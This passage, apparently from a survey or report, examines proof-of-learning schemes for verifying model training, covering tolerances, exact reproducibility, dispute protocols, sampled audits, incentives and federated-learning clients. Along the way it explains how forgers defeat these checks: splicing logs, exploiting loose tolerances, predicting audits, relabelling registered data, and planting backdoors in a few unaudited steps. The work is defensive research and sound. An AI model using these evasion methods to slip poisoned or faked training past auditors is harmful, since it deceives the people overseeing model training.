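The tolerance has to be larger than the worst error of an honest re-run and smaller than the distance between independently trained models. For ResNet-20, independently trained models were 71.4 apart in Euclidean distance, and repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.07. Jia and colleagues say in their blog post that they set the tolerance two orders of magnitude below the distance between independent models, which would be about 0.7 here.

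The right value depends on the hardware, the architecture, the data, the learning rate and the number of steps between checkpoints, so the verifier has to calibrate it before checking anything. In a test with 12 steps between checkpoints, the learning rate had little effect on the error until it reached 1, when training probably became unstable. As a simple rule, Jia and colleagues suggest using the average size of a few training updates. They add that the law could set acceptable ranges.

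The default tolerance in the published code is much looser than the blog post's rule. It allows a Euclidean distance of 10, about a seventh of the distance between independent ResNet-20 models. The code needs some of this extra tolerance because it saves a checkpoint only every 100 steps, which gives errors more time to grow. But a looser tolerance also makes forgery easier.

### Why faking looked as expensive as training

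Jia and colleagues examined how an attacker who has the final weights can build a false log, either backwards from those weights or forwards from a random start.

Working backwards means finding, for given weights $w_t$, earlier weights $w_{t-1}$ from which one training step leads to $w_t$:

$$w_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla L(w_{t-1}) = w_t.$$

No known formula solves this for a deep network, so the attacker has to guess $w_{t-1}$, test the guess and improve it. Each test needs a gradient at the guessed weights, which takes about as much computation as a training step, so one backward step takes at least as much computation as one forward step. In experiments with LeNet-5, a small digit recogniser, a backward step needed roughly ten or more times as many gradient calculations as a forward step.

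Jia and colleagues tested whether the attacker could save work by taking fewer, larger backward steps. On LeNet-5, the errors grew quickly at learning rates above 0.0001. The backward steps must also end at weights that look random. When the researchers trained ResNet models for 50 steps and then inverted 50 steps, the resulting weights failed the test for random initialization by a wide margin.

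An attacker working forwards can splice two genuine logs together. The attacker trains a new model from a random start for a few steps, then jumps to the stolen model and trains that for one more epoch. Only the jump is fake, and a verifier that re-ran 200 random steps out of 78,000 would have a 1 in 390 chance of checking it. But in the experiments the jump was about as large as the distance between two unrelated models, far larger than any honest update, so checking the largest change in each epoch was enough to find it.

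The attacker could also shrink the jump by adding a loss term that pulls the new model towards the stolen weights. The verifier would reject this because the logged loss function would contain the final weights before training had produced them.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the verifier checks the $Q$ largest changes per epoch can make $Q$ genuine updates with a very large learning rate, so that the verifier checks those and misses the jump. Jia and colleagues suggest checking more intervals, adding some random ones, or testing the model's accuracy along the way, since such large updates would probably ruin it.

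The analysis is mainly about someone who steals a model and must forge a training record that ends at that particular model. A dishonest worker in outsourced training has no finished model to start from but can choose which weights to submit.

Even for the thief, Jia and colleagues did not prove that faking a proof takes as much computation as training. They proved that noise makes the number of possible training paths grow exponentially with the number of steps, so an attacker has practically no chance of reproducing the original log. That does not rule out a different log that also passes. For that case they offered a conjecture that working backwards with numerical methods always takes at least as much computation as training, along with experiments on the attacks they had thought of. By 2022 researchers had found ways to fake a proof with less computation. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently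 More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Congyu Fang and the original seven researchers wrote that the first proposal had traded rigorous guarantees for the ability to handle deep networks.

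## The assumptions proof-of-learning rests on

In the same paper, Fang and colleagues asked what would have to be true for the check to be reliable, and identified three assumptions:

- *Reproducibility*: a verifier who repeats an honest training step gets almost the same weights.
- *Representativeness*: checking some of the steps is as good as checking all of them.
- *Cheapness*: nobody can make a valid proof for a finished model with less computation than training takes.

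Nobody has proved any of them, and researchers have made false proofs that passed the check and took less computation than training.

### Reproducibility

If $w_{t+1}$ is the honestly logged result of step $t$ and $w'_{t+1}$ the result of the verifier's re-run, the assumption is that there is a small tolerance $\delta$ for which

$$\|w_{t+1} - w'_{t+1}\| \le \delta \quad\text{for every step } t.$$

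Without such a limit, the verifier could not tell hardware noise from cheating. Jia and colleagues assumed that the noise behaves the same way at every step, so one fixed tolerance would be enough. Fang and colleagues consider this too simple, because the noise can change during training and nobody has a precise model of it. A tolerance loose enough for the noisiest honest step is looser than necessary for the others.

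A verifier can make two kinds of mistake, rejecting an honest step or accepting a false one, and raising the tolerance makes the first rarer but the second more common. Fang and colleagues prove that there is a smallest tolerance at which the verifier accepts a given share of honest steps, and a largest at which it lets through no more than a given share of false ones. For example, if accepting 99.9% of honest steps takes a tolerance of at least 0.5, and letting through at most 1% of false steps allows a tolerance of up to 0.8, any tolerance from 0.5 to 0.8 meets both goals. If the limit on false steps allows only 0.3, no tolerance does.

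The proof does not show how to find either limit. The limit for false steps also depends on what those steps look like. Fang and colleagues assume that false steps follow some probability distribution, but a forger can choose them to suit the verifier's method.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of mistake in *SciCheck*. In their system for checking scientific results, a verifying scientist sets the tolerance by training their own model and re-running short segments of that training. The tolerance is ten times the largest error in these re-runs, measured as a fraction of the distance the weights moved. The check rejected no honest runs on two of three types of network. The third was a convolutional network for telling cats from dogs, and the graphics processor did not repeat its calculations exactly. Tolerances for this network ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, and re-running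 segments led to the rejection of about 3% of honest runs. One verifier, whose tolerance was 0.65, also accepted a segment with an error of 0.58 in which the prover had computed only 35 of the 50 steps.

These networks had at most 500,000 weights. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining, mainly because the verifier had to do a full training run first.

### Scaling the tolerance to the update

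A fixed tolerance is much stricter for large updates than for small ones. If the tolerance is 0.7 and an update has length 7, the verifier's result can differ from the logged one by at most 10%. If the update has length 0.3, the two results could point in opposite directions and still be within the tolerance.

Fang and colleagues therefore propose a tolerance that shrinks with the update. If $g$ is the logged update and $g'$ the verifier's, the step passes when

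$$\|g - g'\| < \alpha\,\min(\|g\|, \|g'\|),$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. The rule limits the difference in direction as well as in length. With $\alpha = 1$, the two updates can be at most 60 degrees apart, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ at most about 6 degrees. The direction matters because an honest step should lower the model's error, and noise that turned the update around would have stopped training from working.

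With $\alpha = 1$, this rule rejected every false proof known at the time. It did not seem to penalize honest provers, since a model trained with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual passed in all five runs.

This is only a partial repair, because 60 degrees is a wide margin and how far a verifier can lower $\alpha$ still depends on the hardware and software. The loosest tolerance in the *SciCheck* experiments, 0.84, would accept updates up to 57 degrees apart. Fang and colleagues leave open how to construct the best possible rule and whether a forger could get past even that.

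### Representativeness

The original protocol checks only the largest changes in each epoch, so these have to represent all the rest. Fang and colleagues call a set of steps *representative* if it contains at least one invalid step whenever the log does. They assume that each log has a representative set smaller than the log itself. Read literally, this is almost trivially true, because any single invalid step in a long log is a representative set on its own. But nobody knows how to find such a set without checking every step.

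One reason is that a false step may leave no trace in later steps. As Xia, Xu and Wang point out in *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for auditing companies that fine-tune language models for others, the later steps can all be correct calculations that start from the wrong weights. Picking the largest updates to check does not solve this, because it looks at each update in isolation. Fang and colleagues argue that a sound method must consider how updates relate to each other, but leave open which updates matter most and why.

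A verifier can instead choose steps at random, which gives a known chance of catching a false one. If a run has 200 steps and the verifier checks ten, the chance of catching at least one false step is 5% if one step is false, 23% if five are, and 41% if ten are.

Random checks work well against a prover who skips a lot of the work. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that 29 random checks have a 95% chance of exposing a run in which a tenth of the segments are fake, however long the run is. But the chance of catching a single fake segment equals the share of segments the verifier checks, which was between 1.5% and 12% in their experiments. To catch one with 95% certainty, the verifier would have to repeat 95% of the training. This matters for backdoors because an attacker may be able to plant one with only a few examples.

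Focusing checks on suspicious-looking training steps helps only if cheating makes a step stand out. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by how much the loss changed and how far the weights moved, then drew more of their random checks from the top of the ranking. In fine-tuning runs of 200 steps, the top group contained nine of 15 steps with an altered learning rate but only one of 15 skipped updates.

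They then calculated how many checks would give a 90% chance of picking a false step. Compared with uniform random checks, the ranking cut audit time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of altered learning rate, but the audit took 38% longer for skipped updates that the ranking missed. A real auditor could not calculate these numbers in advance, because that requires knowing which steps are false. The prover also supplies the figures that the ranking uses, and could smooth them.

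Nguyen and colleagues tried to cover the whole run with less computation by looking for anomalies in statistics about every step. Their detectors caught some kinds of tampering but could not recognise fabricated records that reused genuine statistics. A detector rated a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Cheapness

The third assumption is a narrower form of the requirement that faking a proof take at least as much computation as training. It covers someone who has the finished model and the training data and wants a log of valid steps that ends at exactly the model's weights. It matters in audits as well as ownership disputes, because a hospital that has already built a backdoored update would want such a log.

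Nobody can prove the assumption because too little is known about how deep networks train. Their loss functions have many minima, and many training paths lead to each one. It is an open problem whether knowing a minimum makes it easier to find a path to it. With a convex loss, there can be a single minimum that everyone who trains for long enough will reach, so the final weights would not help distinguish one trainer from another.

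The experiments so far support the assumption. In ResNet-20, two independently trained models ended up farther apart than the length of either model's weight vector, so honest training is very unlikely to arrive at someone else's weights by chance. Fang and colleagues also tested whether a forger could steer training towards a stolen model by choosing the order of the examples, and found that no single training example moved an unrelated model closer to the stolen one, either at the start or after 200 epochs. They believe that no method that takes little compute can produce fully valid logs yet, but expect that progress in learning theory could lead to one.

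They also worked out what kind of logs such a method would have to produce. Suppose that honest training takes 100 hours on average, with a standard deviation of five, and that a forger's logs always take 50 hours to produce. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1% of honest runs could take 50 hours or less. The forger's logs would therefore come from a small set that honest training rarely produces, which might help a verifier recognise them.

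Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, object that existing schemes rest on intuition and observation, and say that the weakness in schemes that re-run steps remains unfixed. Their alternative does not need the training data. The verifier creates artificial examples that reproduce parts of the logged path when used for training, then trains new models on them and tests those models on real data. Examples from an honest log should resemble the real data and produce accurate models, while those from a forged log should produce poor models.

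This method withstood the attacks that had defeated earlier schemes. But it settles ownership by choosing the rival claimant whose log gives the most accurate models, so an auditor with one log from one hospital has no rival log to compare it with.

### Making results match exactly

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights so that a verifier needs no tolerance for numerical differences. Anyone can repeat any training step on an NVIDIA graphics processor, an ordinary PC processor or an Apple chip, and should get the same result down to the last bit.

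They distinguish this from the "deterministic mode" in common machine-learning software, which makes a calculation repeatable only on the same machine. Agreement between different machines took several changes:

- Every machine adds numbers in the same order.
- Every machine rounds a multiplication and the addition after it separately. Some chips would otherwise combine them and round once.
- Every machine treats extremely small numbers as zero, because Apple's graphics chips do.
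- Each random number depends only on a seed and a position in the sequence, so it does not matter how many processors share the work.
- The order of the training data also depends only on the seed and the data, so one machine can rebuild the batches that a whole cluster used.

The main drawback of exact repetition is that it is slower. *Hawkeye*, a 2026 study of differences between graphics processors, notes that disabling the hardware features responsible often slows the computation significantly. The table gives reported overheads for exact repetition, but they come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

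| Method | Model | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues: deterministic fine-tuning | Language models with 7 to 14 billion weights | 9–13% per step |
| Gensyn: library of reproducible operations | Llama model with about 1 billion weights | 60% |
| *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*: higher precision and logged rounding decisions | GPT-2 | 20–40% |

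Xia and colleagues exactly reproduced 2,100 steps across models of these sizes. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones, so they did not have to save the whole model at each checkpoint.

Alternatively, the prover's hardware can stay unchanged while the verifier imitates it. According to Xia and colleagues, *Hawkeye* can reproduce an NVIDIA processor's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. Exact repetition has also worked at a much larger scale when a company controls its own hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1 on fully deterministic infrastructure, using its own TPU chips. But an outside verifier would need access to the same kind of chip or a way to imitate it.

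Even when training steps can be reproduced exactly, checking only a sample of them can miss a false step. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many independent auditors to check individual steps until they have covered the whole run, which takes at least as much total work as the original training. The auditors also need the training data, which the makers of *OPEN-1B* published.

### Settling a dispute at one step

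A verifier can avoid repeating the training if at least two other parties do the same job and compare results, as in Gensyn's *Verde*. If the parties' final weights match, the job is done. If they differ, a referee looks for the first step at which the parties disagree.

Suppose two parties report different results after 78,200 steps. The referee asks both for a fingerprint of their weights at the halfway point. If the fingerprints match, the first disagreement comes later, and otherwise it comes earlier. Repeating this on the remaining range finds the disputed step after at most 17 comparisons. The referee then narrows the dispute to a single operation within that step, such as one matrix multiplication, and re-runs only that.

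This protocol doesn't need a representative sample, since any false step that changes the result leads to a dispute. It requires exact reproducibility, because otherwise two honest parties would often disagree. It also requires at least one honest party, since nobody will raise a dispute if all of them submit the same false result. The referee does little work, but two runs by the parties with Gensyn's library, each with an overhead of 60%, take 3.2 times as much computation as a single ordinary run.

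*TAO* (2025) uses a similar search but does not require exact results. It sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation, based on theoretical limits on rounding errors and on measured errors. Processors can therefore run at their normal speed, and the method works across manufacturers. There is still a trade-off between rejecting honest work and accepting false work, but each tolerance covers only a single operation, so much less noise builds up.

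### Committing before the check

The data fingerprints in the original protocol stop a prover from inventing examples after learning which steps the verifier will check. Jia and colleagues also favoured publishing the data, but Fang and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary because the prover can send the relevant examples to the verifier over a secure channel.

In *ReplayAudit*, the client and the training company fix the dataset and settings before training starts. The company then records a fingerprint of each step and seals the records at the end. The auditor randomly picks which steps to check only after the records are sealed. The working prototype with seven billion weights checks the fingerprints of individual batches but does not yet prove that each batch came from the agreed dataset.

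In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combine fast fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional re-runs. They tested this on language models with 100 million to two billion weights and report minimal overhead for the trainer.

In *SciCheck*, the prover commits to its checkpoints after each epoch and can then delete those the verifier has not randomly selected for checking, which cuts storage by a factor of five to 17. But if the verifier announces its choices epoch by epoch and the total number of checks is fixed, the prover can tell when the last check has happened and fake the rest of the training. Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that the prover cannot use earlier selections to predict later ones.

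They also point out that a prover could commit to segments from one run and deliver the model from another. The verifier can prevent this by checking that each segment starts with the final weights of the previous one, and that the last segment ends with the delivered model.

Committing to poisoned data does not make them harmless, and Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude this case.

### Making cheating unprofitable

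Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, accept that some false proofs will pass and aim only to ensure that a prover who wants to make money earns most by training honestly.

Suppose training costs a prover 100 and the reward is 200, so honest training earns a profit of 100. A prover who skips half the stages spends only 50. If the verifier checks one stage at random, this prover gets the reward half the time, for an expected profit of $0.5 \times 200 - 50 = 50$. If the verifier checks ten stages, the prover almost never gets the reward and loses about 50. A prover who skips only 5% of the stages passes ten checks about 60% of the time, for an expected profit of about 25. Honest training is more profitable in each case, even without a fine for cheating.

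A seed that the prover cannot choose sets the random starting weights and batch order, so the prover cannot reuse an earlier training run. The verifier expects to get the same weights when it repeats a stage. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that different machines round differently and propose using high precision and a very small tolerance, so their design still depends on reproducibility.

Verifiers also need a reason to check proofs. If honest training is always the best choice, no prover cheats, and a verifier can save effort by approving everything. But once verifiers stop checking, provers have a reason to cheat again. Zhao and colleagues call this the *verifier's dilemma*. In their solution, provers train some stages on one of two alternative sequences of batches, a harmless variation that only someone who re-runs the stage can identify. Verifiers earn extra for correctly reporting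 which sequence the prover used.

In the experiments, 20% of 1,000 stages contained such variations, and five verifiers each re-ran 50 stages. Each verifier took 6.1% of the training time, for a total of about 30%. The larger of the two models took up 163 MB, or about 41 million weights at four bytes each.

The guarantee assumes that the prover wants only the reward. A prover who wants to plant a backdoor may need to alter only one stage in 1,000, and 50 checks have at most a 5% chance of catching it. If the reward is 200, the attacker's expected loss is at most 10, so the attacker gains by cheating if the backdoor is worth more than that. Zhao and colleagues say that additional measures, such as anomaly detection, are needed when the prover has an outside interest in the model, and leave these to future work.

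### Why a log cannot prove that a record was not used

Suppose a patient withdraws consent and asks a hospital to prove that it did not train on her scan. A training log that omits the scan would not prove this, even if every step passes the check, because different data can lead to the same weights. Fang and colleagues note this problem, citing earlier work on *machine unlearning*, which tries to make models forget particular records.

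Suppose a model with a single weight $w$ predicts $wx$ for an input $x$. If the correct answer is $y$ and the loss is $(wx - y)^2$, the gradient is $2x(wx - y)$. When $w = 1$, a record with $x = 1$ and $y = 3$ gives a gradient of $-4$, and so does a record with $x = 2$ and $y = 3$. With a learning rate of 0.1, either record changes the weight from 1 to 1.4.

A hospital could therefore train on one record and list the other. A verifier who repeated the step with the listed record would get exactly the logged weight, so even perfect reproducibility would not expose the swap. The verifier can confirm that the listed data can produce these weights, but not that the hospital trained on that data.

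Exact coincidences are much less likely in a deep network, because the gradients have to match for every weight. But if the verifier allows a tolerance, the gradients only have to be close. Each step also averages over a batch, so replacing one example in a batch of 128 changes only 1/128 of the average. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* shows how a model owner accused of training on a particular record can use this to construct a log that leaves out the record and still passes the check.

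Committing to the data before training makes such substitutions harder, especially if the prover cannot choose the starting weights or the batch order. Liu and Sharma claim that their method can determine exactly whether a given record was in the training data. Even a correct answer would apply only to the run that the prover recorded. The hospital could still have used the patient's scan to choose its training settings, or trained on a cropped copy with a different fingerprint.

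## Checking federated clients by proof-of-learning

Proof-of-learning works for rented machines because the model owner already has the training data. In federated learning, a hospital can send the server its update and a complete training log, but the server can't repeat any training step without the hospital's scans.

The hospitals could show scans to the auditor only on request, but auditing a sample of updates would still expose many of the scans. If the auditor re-runs a random 5% of all updates over 200 rounds, and every hospital takes part in every round, a given hospital has about a 1 in 28,500 chance of escaping every audit. If a hospital trains on all of its 1,000 scans in each round, a single audit reveals all of them. If it trains on only one batch of 50 per round, the auditor still sees about ten of its batches, or roughly 40% of its scans.

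### Re-running training on private data

One alternative is to re-run the steps where the data are stored, on *attested hardware*, a processor that isolates a program and signs a statement of which program it ran. In TrustFL, a client trains on its ordinary graphics processor, and the isolated part of its machine then checks the work. *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2023) reports that this is 10 to 100 times as fast as training entirely inside attested hardware. The scans never leave the hospital, but every hospital needs attested hardware, and the evidence comes from a machine on the premises of the hospital being checked.

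The hardware can also record the training instead of repeating it. *Sentinel*, the system in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025), logs which routines ran and how important variables, such as the learning rate, changed. The server compares this log with the program's expected execution. For a small image classifier with 100 clients, Rizzini and colleagues list an overhead of about 1.5 seconds per client per round, plus 5.4 milliseconds for the server's check.

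Hospitals without such hardware can send encrypted scans to trusted hardware at the server. Rizzini and colleagues describe a system by Li and colleagues in which each client registers its dataset beforehand and uploads its encrypted training data with its update. The server's trusted hardware re-runs randomly chosen epochs. It disguises the data with random numbers and leaves the large multiplications to an ordinary graphics processor. For example, to multiply a secret value of 3 by a weight of 2, the trusted hardware adds a random number, 10, to the 3. The graphics processor computes 13 × 2 = 26, and the trusted hardware subtracts 10 × 2 = 20 to get 6. Checking a client that trained VGG19, a mid-sized image classifier, took 21.4 seconds.

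A committee can also re-run the steps without any member seeing the scans. In *secure multi-party computation*, several parties calculate on data while each holds only a random-looking piece of every value. A pixel value of 0.7 might be split among three members as 5.1, −2.6 and −1.8, which sum to 0.7. The members can train on these pieces and reconstruct only the final result.

| Where the re-run happens | What leaves the hospital | What the check relies on |
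|---|---|---|
| The auditor's computer | Readable scans from every audited round | The auditor's discretion |
| The hospital's trusted hardware | A signed result | The chip's maker, and a hospital that cannot tamper with its chip |
| The server's trusted hardware | Encrypted scans | The chip's maker, and a server that cannot tamper with its chip |
| A committee | Random-looking pieces of scans | Members who follow the protocol and do not pool their pieces |

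Clients can also check one another, but in most designs they check something weaker than training. *EIFFeL* checks only the form of an update, not how the client produced it. Each client sends the others pieces of its update and of a proof that the update is valid, and a client that receives faulty pieces flags the sender. If a sender has more flags than there can be malicious clients, at least one flag came from an honest client, so the server excludes the sender. The server also excludes clients that flag too many others, and settles the remaining disputes by inspecting the disputed pieces.

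*FedPoP* (2025) lets a client show a service provider that it took part in training a model, without revealing which client it is. The clients jointly sign the final model, and the signature works even if some have dropped out. Forging a signature would require corrupting a certain number of clients. A client that sent useless updates could still show that it took part.

*SecFL* (Quoc and Fetzer, 2021) runs all training inside trusted hardware so that clients can check one another's work. Quoc and Fetzer write that this exposes all malicious clients, but it can expose only those that alter the program, not those that alter their scans.

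### Re-running steps on split data

Few published systems re-run the training of federated clients. Rizzini and colleagues compared 13 verifiable systems, of which six address whether clients trained correctly, and only the one by Li and colleagues re-runs the training. They limited the comparison to trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing except that a statement is true. This leaves out committees, and with them the closest adaptation of proof-of-learning, which Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OPFL*, published in September 2026. Each client in their design takes one training step per round:

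1. Before training, each client pays a deposit and registers fingerprints of its training inputs in order. The training settings and the tolerance are also fixed at this point.
2. In each round, the client computes its update on its own graphics processor, publishes a fingerprint of it, and sends pieces of the update to the committee.
3. The committee checks the pieces against the fingerprint. A random draw then decides which updates it will audit.
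4. For an audited update, the client also sends pieces of the batch it used. The committee checks the batch against the registered fingerprints and re-runs the step.
5. Updates that pass go on to aggregation. A client that fails loses its deposit, and the server leaves out its update.

The committee's arithmetic differs slightly from a graphics processor's, so the results never match exactly. Su and colleagues measured the differences in honest runs and found that they stay within stable limits. Their check compares 21 percentiles of the absolute and relative differences, along with the single largest difference, against thresholds. Each threshold is the worst value from 100 honest calibration steps, multiplied by a safety factor such as 3 or 4. A small change to every weight would show up in the middle percentiles, and a big change to a few weights would show up in the largest difference.

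The check was tested on a small image classifier and on two language models with 110 million and 600 million weights. For the language models, only small add-ons to the last two layers were trained. For each model, a fifth of 2,000 steps were tampered with by reusing old updates, reversing them, enlarging them, or computing them from false labels. No tampered step both passed the check and had its intended effect, and no honest step failed.

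In a harder test, the attacker knows the rule and searches for a change that passes it and turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. The table gives the highest success rate over all attack strengths tested.

| Check | Small image classifier | 110-million-weight language model | 600-million-weight language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 35% |
| Size limit, as in *EIFFeL* | 89.5% | 32% | 7% |
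| Re-run by Su and colleagues | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attacks also failed when the attacker changed only the 1% of weights that mattered most. Su and colleagues caution that this does not prove security against every choice of weights. They also studied one step at a time, with every step audited, so the results do not show what an attacker could achieve by using up the tolerance in every round.

The time estimates are for a much smaller example, in which five clients train a digit recogniser of about 62,000 weights for 1,000 rounds, with one image per step. Re-running all 5,000 steps takes an estimated 1,920 seconds, re-running 5% takes 96, and re-running 1% takes 19.5. Su and colleagues report that re-running 1% is 625 times faster than a system based on zero-knowledge proofs, but that system proves every step. Re-running every step is about six times faster, and the two sets of timings come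 from different hardware. The estimates also leave out communication, which often takes the most time in this kind of computation.

### What an accepted proof establishes

An accepted proof shows that the update matches, within the tolerance, the result of applying the agreed steps to that round's shared model, using data the client registered beforehand. Rizzini and colleagues point out that this combines two separate claims. A correct calculation means little if the client can choose the data afterwards, and registering a dataset does not show where an update came from.

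The hospital that relabels its tumour scans "clear" can meet both conditions, because every re-run uses the same relabelled scans and produces the same update. Auditing every round or making the arithmetic exact would not help. Su and colleagues exclude this attack and leave it to defences such as robust averaging rules. Their test with false labels covers a different case, in which the update was computed with different labels from the re-run. If the attacker had registered the false labels, the committee would have re-run the step with them and found nothing wrong.

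The check still limits what an attacker can do. A hospital cannot send $100\,(w^* - w_t)$ to replace the shared model with its own, because no agreed training step on ordinary scans produces such an update. If the tolerance allows a deviation of a tenth of the update's length, the hospital can add at most that much to what honest training on its data would give. To do more harm, it has to manipulate its training data.

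The rules therefore have to restrict the data as well. In the earlier example of a one-weight model that predicts $wx$, a record with $x = 1$ and $y = 1{,}001$ would move the weight from 1 to 201 in one correctly computed step. A client that can register any record can get almost any update from this model. For the hospitals, the rules could require pixel values between 0 and 1, allow only two labels, and cap the size of each gradient.

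The rules should also fix the order of the examples. A hospital that chooses its own batches could train on its 300 poisoned scans in every round and never use the other 700. Registration already fixes the number of examples. Without it, the server has to trust the hospital's count. A hospital that claims 99,000 scans would have to register 99,000 entries, though some could be copies.

The timing of registration also matters, because a hospital that registers new examples after seeing the current model could choose ones that give the update it wants. Registering everything before the first round prevents this, but real clients' data change. *On Knowledge Editing in Federated Learning* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes clients that constantly gather new data and delete old data. As a compromise, hospitals could register scans at any time but use them only after several rounds.

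### Auditing a sample of the updates

Re-running every update would at least double the total computation, and usually cost far more once the re-run has to protect the data. An auditor will therefore check only a sample. If each update has a chance $p$ of an audit, and a client cheats in $r$ rounds, the chance of catching it at least once is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^r.$$

Auditing 5% of updates catches a client that cheats in 20 rounds with probability $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$.

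| Rounds in which the client cheats | 1% audited | 5% audited | 10% audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 88% |
| 60 | 45% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

These figures assume that each check is sound, meaning that a false update always fails it. If false updates pass half of the checks, the 64% falls to 40%. If the attacker knows a spoof that always passes, as researchers found for the original protocol, the figure falls to zero.

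As in central training, the client must not be able to predict the audits. In TrustFL, as Zhang and Yu describe it, a client declares which rounds it has completed before it learns whether the server will check it, and the server then picks one of those rounds at random.

Sampling is weak against an attack that needs only one round, such as replacing the whole model, because auditing a random 5% of updates misses it 95% of the time. If a cap on update size forces the attacker to spread the same attack over 60 rounds, the chance of catching it rises to 95%. The server can apply the cap to every update because checking an update's size takes much less computation than checking its training.

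A client caught in round 150 may have cheated in many earlier rounds. Su and colleagues audit updates before aggregation, so an update that fails never enters the model, but any earlier false updates that went unaudited are already in it. To remove them, the server would have to return to a model saved before the client's first unaudited update and retrain from there.

Honest clients also risk being rejected. With 100 hospitals and 200 rounds, auditing 5% of updates means 1,000 re-runs. Su and colleagues saw no false rejections in about 1,600 honest steps per model, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.19%. At that rate, the audit would wrongly reject about two honest updates. A hospital could then lose its deposit over a rounding error, so a failed check should probably lead to a second, more careful one.

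### Clients that skip the work

Some clients want the benefits of federated learning without doing the computation, and have no interest in corrupting the model. *FLoomChecker* (Liang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes "lazy" clients that fabricate their contribution to collect rewards. According to Zhang and Yu, such clients may send random numbers or reuse an update from an earlier round.

A reused update looks more plausible because its size and direction are normal. Re-running the training still exposes it, since the shared model has changed in the meantime. TrustFL also requires clients to train on different data in every round, so an honest client's updates should never repeat. In Sentinel, the server issues a fresh challenge that the client must include in its signed report, which ties the report to one round.

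Sampling works well against lazy clients because skipping a single round saves very little. They have to cheat often, and a modest penalty is enough to deter them. Su and colleagues work this out for a client that skips 100 of its 1,000 rounds. If the computation it saves is worth 1, they set the deposit at

$$\frac{1.1}{P - 0.01},$$

where $P$ is the chance of catching the client, 0.01 allows for the chance that an honest client loses its deposit by mistake, and 1.1 leaves a margin of 10%. With 5% of updates audited, the deposit needs to be only 1.12 times the value of the saved computation. With 1% audited it is 1.76 times.

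Other papers reach similar conclusions with different methods. In *TEE-based Selective Testing of Local Workers in Federated Learning Systems*, Zhang and Muhr combine tests in trusted hardware with automatic payments and find that a few tests are enough to keep clients honest if they care only about money. In *A Game Theory Reward Model for Federated Learning with Probabilistic Verification*, Auricchio, Clough and colleagues (2025) consider it impractical to prove the training in every round. They derive rewards and inspection probabilities that make honest training each client's best choice at the lowest cost to the server. In *FLET*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) use test tasks to discourage free-riders.

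These calculations, like the incentive scheme of Zhao and colleagues, do not cover a hospital that wants to plant a backdoor. For that hospital, the audit only limits how often it can send a false update before someone notices.

### Varied devices, short runs and dropouts

Federated clients use different hardware, whereas rented machines in a data centre may all be alike. A tolerance wide enough for the least precise device gives every other client more room to cheat, and a separate tolerance for each device encourages attackers to claim they have imprecise hardware. Su and colleagues calibrated the check for the 110-million-weight language model on one type of NVIDIA processor and tested it on another. With 20 calibration steps, the check rejected 2% of honest steps on the second processor and 32% of honest steps on texts twice as long. With 100 steps, it rejected none in either case. They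 did not test phones or chips from other makers.

Local runs in federated learning are short and start from weights the server sent, which removes some of the difficulties of the original protocol. The server does not need to test whether the starting weights look random or ask for the history of an earlier model. If the client takes only one step per round, the audit covers the whole round, so the auditor does not have to guess which steps are representative.

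But federated clients usually take many steps per round to reduce communication. Su and colleagues say their method extends to this case, with a separate check for each step. Suppose each hospital takes 100 steps per round, and the auditor checks 5% of the updates by re-running ten steps from each. A hospital that falsifies one step per round then has a 0.5% chance of being caught in each round, and about a 10% chance over 20 rounds.

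The client also has to store checkpoints. For a model with 24 million weights and a checkpoint every ten steps, these take up about 1 GB per round and 190 GB over 200 rounds. As in *SciCheck*, clients could delete the checkpoints that are not drawn for audit.

A fixed tolerance is especially risky in short runs because it can be larger than the whole update from a few steps, so a client could skip the round and still pass. The scaled tolerance of Fang and colleagues avoids this.

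Phones often lose their connection or run out of battery. In the design of Su and colleagues, the client has to send pieces of its training batch after the audit draw, so a cheating client could disconnect when its update is drawn. If the server counts a missing response as a failure, it punishes honest clients that lost power or connection. If it doesn't, cheating carries no risk. In the design of Li and colleagues, clients avoid this problem by uploading the encrypted data with the update, before they can know whether they will be checked, but they have to send far more data. For 100 hospitals with permanent connections, a response deadline is probably enough.

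### Checking hidden updates

Under secure aggregation, the server has no individual update to compare with a re-run of the client's training. A proof about an update is also useless unless that same update goes into the sum, because a hospital could train honestly for the auditor and submit a different update under its masks.

Su and colleagues solve this by having the committee forward the pieces it has checked directly to the aggregation step, so the client cannot submit a second version. No committee member sees a whole update.

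The checks must finish before the sum is complete, because afterwards the server could remove a rejected update only by learning what it was. Each audited round therefore waits for the committee's re-run, which takes under half a second per step for the 62,000-weight digit recogniser but could take a very long time for a large model.

The committee announces only whether each update passed. An auditor who arrives after training has only these verdicts and the fingerprints, so they must trust the committee's honesty or ask the hospitals to share their data again.

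## Zero-knowledge proofs and attested hardware for federated training

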